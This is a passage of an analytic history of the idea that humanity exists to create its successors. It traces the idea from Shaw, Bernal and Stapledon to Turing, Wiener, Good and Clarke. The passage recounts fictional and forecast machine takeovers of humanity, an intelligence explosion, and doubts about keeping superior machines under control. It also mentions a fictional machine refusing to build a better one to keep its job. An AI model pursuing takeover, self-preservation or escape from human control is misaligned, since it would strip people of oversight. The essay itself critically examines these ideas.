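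In the same play, a young scientist named Pygmalion makes a man and a woman in his laboratory, and they turn out to be vain liars. The woman picks up a stone to throw at her mate, and when Pygmalion stops her, she bites him and the bite kills him. "I had as much right to kill him as he had to make me", she argues. One of the Ancients calls the pair "loathsome dolls", and another orders the young people to destroy the bodies along with the laboratory refuse. Shaw put evolved and manufactured successors on stage together, but he gave only the evolved ones a destiny.

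### Minds drawn together

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* in China in the late 1930s. His religious superiors would not let him publish it, so it came out only in 1955, after his death. He held that all matter has a faint inner side, and that consciousness increases as matter becomes more complex, from molecules to cells to animals with large brains. In humans, he thought, consciousness becomes able to reflect on itself.

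In the next stage of Teilhard's theory, growing numbers and better communications press human minds together, because people living on a globe cannot spread out for ever. These minds form a layer of thought around the planet, which Teilhard called the noosphere. He expected it to converge at last on the Omega Point, where minds unite with one another and with God. He insisted that individuals would become more fully themselves in this union, as people can in love, rather than dissolve into it. He also argued that Omega must already exist, because it draws evolution towards itself. This makes the theory teleological in the strictest sense, since the goal of evolution is also a cause of it.

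For Teilhard, humanity's successor is humanity itself, united and joined to God. People can help bring about this union or refuse it, but they do not construct Omega. In a 1947 essay, he welcomed the new electronic computers as parts of a common human brain. He expected them to speed up its thinking, not to become its rival.

In a scathing 1961 review, the biologist Peter Medawar complained that Teilhard used words such as "energy" and "tension" as if he had measured something. The complaint is serious because Teilhard's argument needs a general force that drives life towards complexity. Natural selection provides no such force, and bacteria have thrived for billions of years while remaining simple.

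### The managing director of evolution

Julian Huxley, one of the biologists who had combined Darwin's theory with genetics, did not believe in God, but he wrote an admiring introduction to the English translation of Teilhard's book. In *Transhumanism* (1957), he wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself in human beings. He said it was as if man had suddenly become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", without being asked whether he wanted the job and without being able to refuse it.

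By this Huxley meant that people already determine the future course of evolution on Earth, whether they intend to or not. That is largely true, since farming, hunting and building determine which species flourish. He also called this role humanity's "inescapable destiny". But determining a course doesn't imply a destination, since a driver who has fallen asleep also determines where the car goes. *The Fork on the Road for Homo Futura*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, gives a slightly different account of his reasoning, in which humans incur a moral obligation to direct evolution because only they can comprehend the whole process. Knowledge and power may well oblige people to be careful, but they don't establish what people should aim for.

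Huxley drew humanity's task from his own values. He wrote that it came down to "the fullest realization of man's possibilities", which for him included beautiful towns, better education, techniques of spiritual experience and a check on population growth. In 1942 he had written that people must make their purposes for themselves and cannot find them in nature. His later talk of destiny is therefore best understood as a recommendation, and he added that the species can transcend itself "if it wishes".

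Huxley defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", then predicted a kind of existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, a fossil human hundreds of thousands of years old. The definition is hard to reconcile with the prediction, though in both, people transform themselves. Huxley had supported eugenics since his student days, but in the essay he goes no further in that direction than asking for "quality of people, not mere quantity".

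### Purpose without machines

The language of purpose seems to have come largely from these writers, and the idea of a machine successor from Butler. They wrote about bridges, cosmic duties and generations that suffer for their betters, but none of them gave humanity the task of building a machine to replace it. Butler's letters about machines contain no such language of purpose. The language passed from one writer to another. Reade influenced Wells, Wells and Huxley wrote a popular survey of biology together, and Huxley helped introduce Teilhard to English readers.

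However, much of this language was older than the theory of evolution. Reade set out to found a new religion, and Fedorov and Teilhard were Christians who made the resurrection and the union of souls with God part of natural history. These writers mostly attached an existing idea of purpose to evolution.

In the books on evolution that he wrote after *Erewhon*, Butler argued that living things develop through memory and effort, and he accused Darwin of banishing mind from the universe. Shaw repeated the accusation with approval and drew on those books for his idea of creative evolution. But Butler never suggested that living things were striving to produce machines.

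## When did designed successors become something to hope for?

Designed successors became something to hope for in the late 1920s, mostly through two scientists working in Cambridge. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane described people who breed a new human species to live on Venus. Two years later J. D. Bernal described surgeons turning people into brains in cylinders, which join into larger minds. Reade and Wells had already promised magnificent descendants but had said little about how anyone would produce them. Haldane and Bernal described how to do it, and they knew that many readers would find the results repulsive.

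### Bred for Venus

"The Last Judgment", the essay that closes Haldane's *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (1927), is written as a broadcast to infants on Venus about forty million years from now. The infants learn that people on Earth lived about three thousand years each and were happy. These people took their energy from the tides, which slowed the Earth's rotation and eventually brought the moon so close that it broke up and fell on them. They had known of the danger for millions of years, but most of them cared less about their species dying out than about their own deaths.

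A few hundred thousand felt differently and "determined that though men died, man should live for ever". They bred selectively for ten thousand years to produce a race that could live on a tenth of the Earth's oxygen and had a body temperature six degrees higher. Anyone who disliked the experiment could leave, and many in every generation did. Those who stayed gradually lost their pride, their personal preferences in mating, and their pity. Their descendants on Venus have an extra sense for radio waves, through which the community speaks to every person day and night, and nobody can shut it out. The Venusians used the last crew to arrive from Earth for experiments, because the two groups could no longer have children together.

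The Venusian narrator sees little reason to regret the destruction of the old species, because "happiness does not summate". He argues that ten million happy people are not a million times better than ten, but that ten million people who cooperate perfectly form a super-organism that can do things no individual could. But even if happiness cannot be added up, each person who burned still lost a life worth having. The narrator also never explains why achievement should matter more than happiness.

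The Spectator (1927) called the Venus colony a "happy ending", perhaps with some irony. Haldane called it a "monstrous ant-heap" in his epilogue, and wrote that his own ideal lay somewhere between it and the selfish contentment of the people on Earth. He saw no reason why the future should follow his ideals or anyone else's. Yet on the last page he warned that humanity must either prove that "its destiny is in eternity and infinity", and that the individual hardly matters beside it, or perish with its planet. He was therefore recommending, as a condition of survival, something close to a society he disliked. He also thought that if a good life means serving a plan larger than oneself, people have a duty to grasp how large such a plan might be, "whether it be God's or man's", though he did not say that any such plan existed.

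### A brain in a cylinder

Bernal thought Haldane's method was too slow. He believed breeding might make people as varied as dogs and goldfish, and perhaps produce new species, but would always be limited by what flesh and blood can do. In his first book, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), he proposed altering the body directly. The book belonged to a popular series on the future to which Haldane and Bertrand Russell also contributed, and the Daily Herald greeted it with the headline "NO MORE SEX!", according to *Worldly Devils*, a blog post by the historian Patrick McCray. Arthur C. Clarke later called it the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made.

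Like Butler in "Lucubratio Ebria", Bernal began with tools. The first ape-like ancestor to pick up a stone temporarily added a foreign substance to its body. Clothes and spectacles are more permanent additions, but they stay outside the skin. Bernal thought the decisive step would come when people put such additions inside their bodies. He believed they would want to because civilised people live increasingly by their minds, and the body is an inefficient way of keeping a mind running. A modern worker's limbs, he wrote, are "mere parasites" that use nine-tenths of the energy in the worker's food and need exercise to prevent disease.

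Bernal explained the change through what he called a fable. Sooner or later some eminent physiologist will break his neck, or wear out his body beyond repair, and will have to give up either his body or his life. If surgeons keep his brain supplied with fresh blood, he can go on thinking. Experimenters had already done this with a dog, and Bernal considered that three-quarters of the way to doing it with a person. But a brain cut off from the world would be as good as dead, so the surgeons would connect its nerves to electrical apparatus that could carry messages in both directions.

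Once the operation was reliable, Bernal thought, it might become the normal culmination of a life. People would begin in a factory that grows babies outside the womb, then spend between sixty and a hundred and twenty years in a "larval" state, which they could fill with dancing, poetry and love-making without feeling that they were wasting their time. Then they would enter something like a chrysalis, in which surgeons would remove the body and graft on new organs. Afterwards, they would have to learn to use these organs.

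The adult that emerged would be a short, rigid cylinder containing a brain in warm fluid. An external machine would do the work of heart, lungs and gut. Its eyes would look into an optical box connected to telescopes, microscopes and television. Other nerves could detect radio waves, X-rays or very high-pitched sound, and the pain nerves could signal mechanical faults. Its limbs would resemble a crustacean's and range from delicate manipulators to powerful levers. It would seldom need to travel, because it could use sense organs and tools in distant places, which other people could use afterwards.

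Bernal foresaw the objection that people with ordinary bodies could operate all this equipment from outside. He conceded that at first a healthy person might do it better, but replied that the cylinder's occupant would still be "better off than a dead man". That gives the dying physiologist a good reason to have the operation, but it gives a healthy person none. For healthy people, Bernal relied on the claim that the body must one day limit what humans can do, and that normal man is therefore "an evolutionary dead end", but he did not show this. The brain in the cylinder would have the same limits on its thinking as any human brain, and a person in an armchair could use the same remote eyes and arms. The brain might well think worse in the cylinder, since even a missed night's sleep affects people's judgement. Bernal admitted later in the book that changes to the body might have mental consequences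 that "wreck the whole organism". And if stones and spectacles already count as part of us, our tools can go on evolving while our bodies stay as they are.

### Compound minds

Bernal saw the cylinder as only a first step. He reasoned that if surgeons can connect a nerve to an electrical device, they can also connect it to a cell in another person's brain, by wire or radio. People would first use these links to exchange thoughts, and later leave them open until several brains worked as one organism. Each brain would keep some individuality because the connections inside it are denser than those between brains.

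A single brain might last three hundred years, or perhaps a thousand. But a compound mind need never die, because it could absorb its members' memories and feelings and replace each member who died. Its members would also escape the isolation of ordinary people, who can never quite feel what another feels. This is a more attractive reason for the change than saving energy on limbs, though linking brains does not obviously require giving up the rest of the body.

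Bernal expected people to create artificial life as well, but he did not expect it to succeed them. They would keep it "ancillary to human activity" and let it evolve freely only in experiments. Inside the compound minds, artificial living material would take over memory, reflexes and other lesser functions. He thought synthetic apparatus could eventually replace the original brain cells one at a time without breaking the continuity of consciousness. The successors he imagined are therefore transformed humans, even though no part of the original human may remain.

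Bernal described the end of the old line calmly. He wrote that the heritage of the first life on Earth would dwindle until it survived only as "some curious relic". The new life would keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old". He thought this change was as important as the first appearance of life, and might be just as gradual. Humanity might eventually become clouds of atoms that communicate by radiation, and then perhaps only light.

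Much depends on what Bernal meant by "spirit", and he never said which memories, attachments or values had to survive. He even allowed that consciousness "may end or vanish" in these last stages, and wrote only that this "may be an end or a beginning". George Eliot, by contrast, had treated a planet without consciousness as the worst result of the machines she imagined.

### Living to think

In the last chapter, Bernal considered why people would go through with any of this, and asked, "What is the effective purpose of the human race as it now is?" He set aside the answer "For the glory of God" because it would apply equally to the rest of creation. He wanted to know what societies organise themselves to do. He thought insect societies exist to raise their young, while human societies exist to feed people and keep them comfortable. He expected capitalist or Soviet planning to meet those needs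 for everybody eventually, even if stupidity delayed it for centuries. People would then either settle into permanent enjoyment or find something new to live for.

Intelligence began as a way for primates to satisfy their desires in a difficult world, but Bernal believed that we might "come to live to think instead of thinking to live". He compared this to some plants taking up eating and becoming animals that lived to eat, and some fish taking up breathing and becoming animals that lived to breathe. The analogy is poor, because land animals breathe only to stay alive. But Bernal hardly needs it, since many people already study mathematics or the stars for their own sake. His argument doesn't explain why thinking should matter so much more than the other things people enjoy for their own sake, such as dancing, that people should give up their bodies for it.

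In Bernal's account, humanity's purpose is understanding, and the brains in cylinders are better equipped to pursue it, so this is also not quite the claim that humanity exists to create its successors. No one made humans for this purpose, but they might acquire it once they had enough to eat.

Bernal knew that his readers might find the whole programme pointless. He replied that an educated Athenian would probably not have seen the civilisation of 1929 as a worthy culmination of his own efforts. People get what they want, change in the process, and then want something else. He also expected the people of the future to have discovered that "happiness is not an end of life". Even if all this is true, it doesn't help anyone decide whether to start. Most drastic changes to a person's brain would produce somebody with new desires, and that person's satisfaction would be no evidence that the change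 had been wise.

### The scientists and everyone else

Bernal doubted that all of humanity would change, noting that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. Earlier aristocracies had fallen, or the rest of the population had caught up with them. He thought scientists might be different, because they could change themselves physically and go on changing. They and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would run the world as an efficient machine for food and comfort while investigating nature for themselves. Everyone else would have peace, plenty and the arts, and psychologists would know how to keep them in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". By the time the majority noticed that something terrifying had happened, they would be unable to stop it.

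Bernal saw two obstacles. Science depends on the rest of society for technicians, money and a constant supply of talented recruits. Scientists are also ordinary people outside their work, and nobody would be more shocked to hear that they were raising up a new species and abandoning the old one. But Bernal, a Marxist, expected both obstacles to weaken. He thought that in a secure Soviet state scientific institutions would gradually become the government, and that scientists would come to feel more loyalty to science than to humanity.

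Bernal wrote that one could then say either that the scientists had left humanity behind or that "the humanity that counts" had changed as a whole, without those who were "too stupid or too stubborn to change". The second description makes a replacement sound like a transformation by excluding the people being replaced from humanity. Bernal recognised that if there was not room for both kinds on Earth, the better organised might have to reduce the numbers of the others, supposedly in self-defence. Space travel offered a gentler solution. The scientists would leave, and the old mankind would keep the Earth, perhaps as a "human zoo" whose inhabitants never realised that they were there for observation and experiment.

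Bernal gave this scheme, "or something like it", "about an even chance of occurring". He based this on tendencies he saw in the science and politics of his own time, but he gave no date and did not explain how he arrived at the figure. The description is so loose that it is hard to say what would count against the estimate.

*Worldly Devils* places Bernal, optimistically, on the side of those who want to mechanise humanity. That seems right on the whole, since he thought even the zoo ought to please both sides, with knowledge for the scientists and a good life on Earth for the humanists. But he was less sure than this suggests. He expected readers might feel distaste at the bodily changes, and wrote, "I have felt it myself in imagining them". He thought that people on each side had to follow their own desires and accept that their opponents might be equally right. He ended the book by asking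 whether humanity would turn away from a future that offends its earliest desires, or would learn to desire it. In a 1968 foreword, he wrote that he still felt "a great attachment" to the book.

Bernal thought people had to overcome their distaste for mechanisation before they could make progress. Winston Churchill responded differently to the same worry in his 1931 essay "Fifty Years Hence". Haldane's Venusians had bred pity out of themselves. Churchill, according to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, wanted mercy, pity, peace and love to grow as fast as science did.

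### The Great Brains

In 1930 the English writer Olaf Stapledon imagined beings much like Bernal's brains, but portrayed them as miserable. His novel *Last and First Men* follows a long series of human species, of which ours is the first. The Third Men love to manipulate living things, and some of them want to breed purely for intelligence. They argue that machines already do the work of hands, so people should produce "a man who is nothing but man". Their rulers object that such a creature would be badly unbalanced.

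The experimenters first produce a brain twelve feet across, which goes mad and dies at age four. After another four hundred years they succeed with one grown in pigeon-holes inside a concrete tower. It has pumps for a heart and an electric fan for lungs. It is boundlessly curious but feels no tenderness. It comes to rule its makers and builds some ten thousand more Great Brains. Its loyal servants realise too late that they have been "helping to produce their supplanters". The Brains kill all the Third Men except for a docile variety and a few caged specimens.

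Then the Brains stop making progress, because they know almost everything but understand none of it. Thousands of years of cruel experiments on the captives do not help. Eventually they notice that the captives value love, art and their own bodies with the same clear conviction that the Brains feel about knowledge. The Brains lack the bodies and the lower parts of the brain needed to share these values, and they cannot rebuild themselves radically enough to gain them. They decide instead to design a better species, the Fifth Men, who may reach perfect knowledge on their behalf. They conclude that "to refrain from this work would be irrational".

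The Brains come closer than any other beings in these books to making the creation of a successor their purpose. They choose this purpose themselves, because they have discovered their own flaws. They give their successors complete bodies and passions, and limit their lifespan to about three thousand years so that the successors will not mistake themselves for "life's final expression".

The Brains' discovery also points to a weakness in Bernal's plan. Bernal had asked whether his mechanised people would have emotions, and answered that their psychology "must remain a mystery". Stapledon's story shows how much Bernal was leaving to chance, though it isn't evidence about brains. If people need bodies to care about things, a mind that gave up its body to think might no longer have any reason to do so.

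The Great Brains fail to understand the Fifth Men they have created and try to tyrannise over them instead of stepping aside. The resulting war wipes out the Brains, kills many of the Fifth Men and destroys civilisation.

### Machine heirs in fiction

Haldane, Bernal and Stapledon all imagined a future that belonged to descendants of humans, however strange, while some writers of the same period imagined one that belonged to manufactured beings.

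Karel Čapek's robots in *R.U.R.* (1920) are made of living material, but the factory leaves out feelings and the ability to reproduce because workers have no use for them. When the robots rebel, the last people plan to bargain with the secret formula for making more robots, but they find that it no longer exists, so humans and robots both seem certain to die out. Taylor and Dorin's *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes how Alquist, the last human, then meets two robots who seem to have developed love and the ability to have children, so something like human life may go on. The ending is hopeful only because the robots have acquired what their designers left out.

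S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", published in the magazine *Weird Tales* in the same year as Bernal's book, is much bleaker. Technology keeps accelerating until machines need no human mechanics, reproduce themselves and design their own offspring, and humanity becomes extinct. Like Butler in 1863, Wright suggested that people could have prevented this only by destroying the machines, in his case through a sufficiently disastrous war. He presented the takeover as the next stage of evolution, but one to fear. Still, he implied that the later machines would be magnificent, comparing people who admired those of the early twentieth century to an ape pulling branches together for shelter, unable to foresee "the dim magnificence of a cathedral dome".

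John W. Campbell told a similar story as a consolation. In *The Last Evolution*, people and machines have worked together happily for centuries, although the human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million. Only two scientists, Roal and Trest, survive the alien invasion, shielded by a machine called F-2. Trest asks whether it is worth being alive. Roal answers that man was always a parasite, who lived first on plants and later on food that machines made for him. Simple life could begin by accident, he says, but a machine that can copy itself could not, so nature needed life to build one. "This day Life has done its duty", he concludes, and nature has removed the parasite.

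Roal's speech comes very close to the claim that humanity exists to create its successors, and it includes an argument. But the argument shows at most that machines could not have come about without life. Steam railways could not have developed as they did without coal, but that does not mean coal formed in order to drive trains. Calling life's contribution a "duty" also implies that life owed it to someone, and Roal never says to whom.

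He has good reason to want to believe it, since everyone he knew except Trest is dead. Campbell also made succession easy to accept by having aliens do the killing. The machines fight to save their makers, fail, and promise to complete humanity's dreams in its name, so nobody has to decide whether people should give way to them. Campbell was less cheerful about living alongside such helpers in "The Machine" (1935), which he published under a pseudonym. In that story, a machine that provides for every need sees that its people are degenerating and leaves the planet so they can learn to look after themselves.

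Even in *The Last Evolution*, making a successor is dangerous. The first being of pure force that F-2 creates tells it, "You, of matter, are inefficient", and immediately tries to destroy it. F-2 survives only because it has a more powerful weapon within reach. The second being turns out to be benevolent and sends the invaders home. F-2 narrates the story about 125,000 years later, when beings of force have taken over the solar system. It is the last of its kind and is about to follow Roal and Trest "into eternal oblivion".

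## What did the first computer scientists expect of machines cleverer than people?

The first computer scientists expected that machines cleverer than people would be possible, and most thought people might lose control of them. Unlike Campbell and Stapledon, who had imagined their machines, these scientists worked with real computers, which by the early 1960s could play a fair game of draughts. Some had read Butler.

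### Turing on the radio

Alan Turing, the mathematician who described a general-purpose computer in 1936, before anybody had built one, gave his forecast on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. His talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), disputed the common claim that nobody can make a machine think for them. He proposed a machine that learns from experience. A schoolmaster who didn't know how it worked inside would teach it, using one key for pleasure and another for pain.

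Turing then supposed, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible. He expected great opposition to building them, unless people had become more tolerant in religious matters since Galileo's day. Intellectuals would also object, for fear of losing their jobs, but Turing thought they were probably mistaken, since there would be plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machines had begun to think, he expected them to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore", he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

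Turing ends the talk there, without welcoming the takeover or proposing to prevent it. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on his view of intelligent machines, observes that he singled out intellectuals as the people with something to fear. He was teasing people much like the professors on the panel, so it is hard to tell how seriously he meant the last line. But the reasoning before it is serious enough, since a mind that never dies and can always consult others like it would have a real advantage over a human one.

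The last step of Turing's argument is weak, because he gave reasons to expect machines to become cleverer than people but none to expect them to want control or be able to get it. Butler's machines ruled because people depended on them, and they did not have to be clever. Turing may have had this dependence in mind, but he did not say so.

In another broadcast that year, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing considered keeping the machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which people don't worry about because it would take so long. Like the Erewhonian who wrote the treatise against machines, he was describing injured pride, which people can suffer without coming to any other harm.

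Turing came nearest to giving humanity a purpose in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), when he answered the objection that only God can give a thing a soul. He suggested that people who build thinking machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children. In both cases they would be instruments of God's will, "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". This would make building such machines a kind of service. But Turing was arguing on believers' terms, and he said in the same passage that theological arguments did not much impress him.

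### Wiener's copies and wishes

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He also took up Butler's idea that machines would come to dominate people. In a 1948 passage that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that automatic factories had turned this from a metaphor into an immediate problem. His main concern was what would happen to workers when machines did their jobs.

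Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) takes its title from the clay figure that a rabbi of Prague was supposed to have brought to life. Genesis describes God making man in his own image, and Wiener asked whether a machine could make another machine in its own image. He first distinguished a pictorial image, which looks like the original, from an operative image, which does what the original does, whatever it looks like. Pygmalion's statue was only a pictorial image of a woman until the gods brought it to life and made it an operative one.

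Wiener treated a machine as a device that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. To copy an unknown machine, an engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into it and into a set of standard circuits. Given enough time, the noise will come close to any possible signal. Multiplying the unknown machine's output by each circuit's output and averaging over time shows how much of that circuit the copy needs. If these results directly set the dials on a second machine, it will behave like the first, and nobody has to understand how either works. Since each copy can serve as the next original, later copies inherit any small errors, and natural selection could act on the copies as it did on Alfred Marshall's imagined machines.

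Wiener called this an existence proof, meaning that it shows one way machines could reproduce. Somebody still has to supply the second machine, with all its circuits and dials, and Wiener did not predict that machines would surpass humanity by reproducing. The comparison with God interested him because a creator can lose to his own creature. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a draughts program that learned from its games and for a time regularly beat him. Wiener thought this made better sense of the Devil's contests with God in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*.

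Wiener worried less about machines that could beat people at draughts than about "gadget worshipers", his name for people who want to hand decisions over to machines. They admire machines partly because they are impatient with slow, unpredictable human beings, and partly because they want something else to take the blame for a disastrous choice. Wiener thought that whoever pressed the button in an atomic war would excuse himself by blaming a machine.

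Wiener compared such a machine with the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple wish on the paw for £200, and get it as compensation for the death of their son. Similarly, a machine programmed to win a war game will pursue victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory. "A goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals", he warned, and designers would have to foresee far more than they were used to. In Wiener's argument, a machine can destroy its makers while doing what they asked, without any ambition or contempt for them. Turing's broadcast left out this danger.

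Wiener wrote that any sensible man would consider human purposes "paramount" in dealings between people and machines, but he did not argue for this. Anyone who thinks humans ought to give way to better beings disagrees. Wiener's warnings about machines that follow instructions too literally would not persuade them, since they might be happy with a machine that had good purposes of its own.

He also reported that friends who played chess well expected machines to reach master level in ten to twenty-five years, after which people would lose interest in the game. They were right about the machines, which reached that level in 1983. But people kept playing chess, so an activity does not seem to become pointless when machines are better at it.

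### Von Neumann's singularity

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to design the early computers, argued in lectures in 1949 that machines above a critical level of complexity could do more than copy themselves. Each could build a machine more complex than itself, while machines below that level could build only simpler ones. He died in 1957 before finishing this theory.

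The remark that later writers quote most often is about technological progress in general rather than machines cleverer than people. In an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled one of their conversations, about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it made to people's lives. Ulam wrote that this seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving in the ordinary way, and near an essential singularity the function behaves especially wildly.

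Ulam wrote this one sentence from memory, and it is not clear whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". He did not mention intelligent machines, and Vernor Vinge, who made the term famous, conceded in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of normal progress rather than superhuman minds. Ulam also did not say whether the change would be good or bad. Human affairs "as we know them" could end because people had become immortal or because they had destroyed themselves.

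### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician, worked with Turing on German codes during the war and played chess with him. In a lecture at IBM, published as *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he said that if machines took over the job of designing machines, they would set off an "explosion", after which nobody would need to work. He said this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

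*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes how the explosion might start. Good supposed that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would probably cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton only a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good eventually wanted a single machine, under the control of the United Nations. If the Americans and the Russians each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. He guessed all this would happen in 1978. If machine intelligence turned out to have a limit, he thought the best hope of an explosion in science would be specially bred men and women, an idea Haldane's readers would have recognised.

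The famous version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up only two sentences, which can be set out as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
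4. People were able to design the first ultraintelligent machine, so it should be able to design one better than itself.
5. The new machine would be a better designer still, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every machine after it.

Good's argument needs the fourth step, though he did not spell it out. A machine could be a better designer than any human and still be unable to improve on itself, for example if its makers had hit on a good design by luck, or if nothing much better was possible. The fifth step also has a gap. Suppose that the first machine is 10 points better than the best human on some scale, and that each generation adds half as much as the one before, so 5 points, then 2.5, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but none is ever 20 points ahead of the best human. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong, because it would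 not follow if improvements became harder to find faster than the machines became better at finding them. People would be left behind in any case, because the first machine is by definition cleverer than any of them.

Good considered two other objections. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that one built for double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. He also mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good replied that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. It would then be its own successor, much as humans are in accounts where they transform themselves.

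Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition. It is a strange safeguard, because people would have to trust the machine's advice on how to control it before they had any control.

### Survival or extinction

Good's article begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Of everything these scientists wrote, this comes closest to setting humanity a task. But Good treats the machine as a means to human survival, whereas someone who believes that humanity exists to create its successors treats human survival as a means to creating them.

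The intelligence explosion does not support the opening sentence either. The argument concerns how capable machines would become, and a person could accept all of it and still think that nobody should build the first one. Good knew that the machine's value was a separate question. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and put the machine at a million times that, or one "megakeynes". But he admitted that "the sign is uncertain", so the machine might do that much harm instead. It could give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make it redundant.

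Good later became pessimistic about these machines. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), describes a biographical note that Good wrote in the third person in 1998 for an award from a computing society. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death. In the note, Good recalled his earlier opening sentence and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition meant we could not prevent the machines from taking over, and that we were lemmings.

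Barrat wrote his book to warn about the dangers of AI, but he quotes the note directly and its meaning is plain. Good's reason is also sound. It is Butler's argument about competing owners of machines, applied to governments. In 1962 Good had expected the American and Russian machines to settle their differences at a summit. By 1998 he doubted that the countries building such machines could hold back long enough for anyone to make them safe. He reached the opposite conclusion about what an intelligence explosion would mean for people without having to withdraw any step of his argument for it.

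### Minsky's aside

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar forecast in *Scientific American* in 1966. He expected rapid evolution to begin once programs could really improve themselves, and thought it unreasonable to suppose machines would become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He wrote that whether or not we could keep some control of them, "assuming that we would want to", the presence of superior beings would utterly change what people do and hope for.

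Wiener and Good had both assumed that people would want to keep control of the machines. They and Turing were making predictions, mixed with jokes and warnings, and none of them seriously argued that humanity's purpose was to build the machines. Minsky was also making a prediction, but his aside allows that people might choose to let superior machines go their own way, though he did not say why they would.

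## How did space-age futurists turn machine succession into a human purpose?

Space-age futurists did this mainly by adding machines to the story of evolution and describing humanity's part in it as an honour. The most influential was Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer. In 1968 he quoted Minsky's aside about whether people would want to control superior machines, called it "ominous", and complained that almost no study of computers had addressed the question. Clarke had been discussing the problem since 1961, in two essays for Playboy and a television broadcast.

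### The tool that becomes a successor

Clarke's first essay appeared in July 1961 and became "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He kept revising the book until 1999, but Arsov (2025), who compares the editions in *Quotes*, records mostly technical updates to this chapter.

Clarke's argument begins about a million years ago with a primate that picked up sticks and stones. An animal that depends on tools needs to stand upright and have skilful hands, and it can manage without large canine teeth. Because tools favoured these human traits, Clarke thought it more accurate to say that "tools invented man" than the reverse. The ape-men who first used tools became obsolete and died out. Butler had told a similar story in 1865 about an ape with a stick. Clarke believed the cycle was about to begin again. The ape-men's tools had caused them to evolve into their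 successors, but this time "the tool we have invented is our successor", and it would develop far faster than any animal.

Clarke then argued that flesh is a poor material for thinking machines. An eye made of water and jelly is a miracle of evolution, but a cheap camera takes a better picture. Nerve cells are slow and bulky, and the body spends most of its energy rebuilding itself. John von Neumann had calculated that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient than living ones, so Clarke thought a computer as powerful as a brain might fit in a matchbox. Machines can also survive the vacuum of space and journeys that last centuries. Clarke expected intelligence to reach its full stature in space, because it develops through struggle. But he had just said that machines are largely indifferent to the conditions there, which would leave them little to struggle with.

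Clarke's comparison with the ape-men doesn't support his case for machine succession. The ape-men's successors were their own descendants, and their stone tools never became their rivals, so his case has to rest on the engineering. Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, doubted that tools were so important even in prehistory. In *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970), he warned against over-stressing stone tools, which were crude for hundreds of thousands of years. He thought biologists who treated toolmaking as the key to early human survival had neglected many other activities.

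Clarke wrote that where this leaves man is not very important, "except, of course, to Man". He expected a brief golden age of partnership, in which people might merge with machines as Bernal had proposed. He thought the organic part would eventually become a hindrance and the machines would go on without it. He thought people had nothing to fear, because "the higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness". He offered no evidence, and his own examples count against this claim, since the ape-men and the Neanderthals gained nothing from the cleverer beings who came after them.

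Clarke ended the chapter by arguing that since no individual lives for ever, we shouldn't expect humanity to either. He quoted Nietzsche's description of man as a rope between the animal and the superhuman, and added, "That will be a noble purpose to have served."

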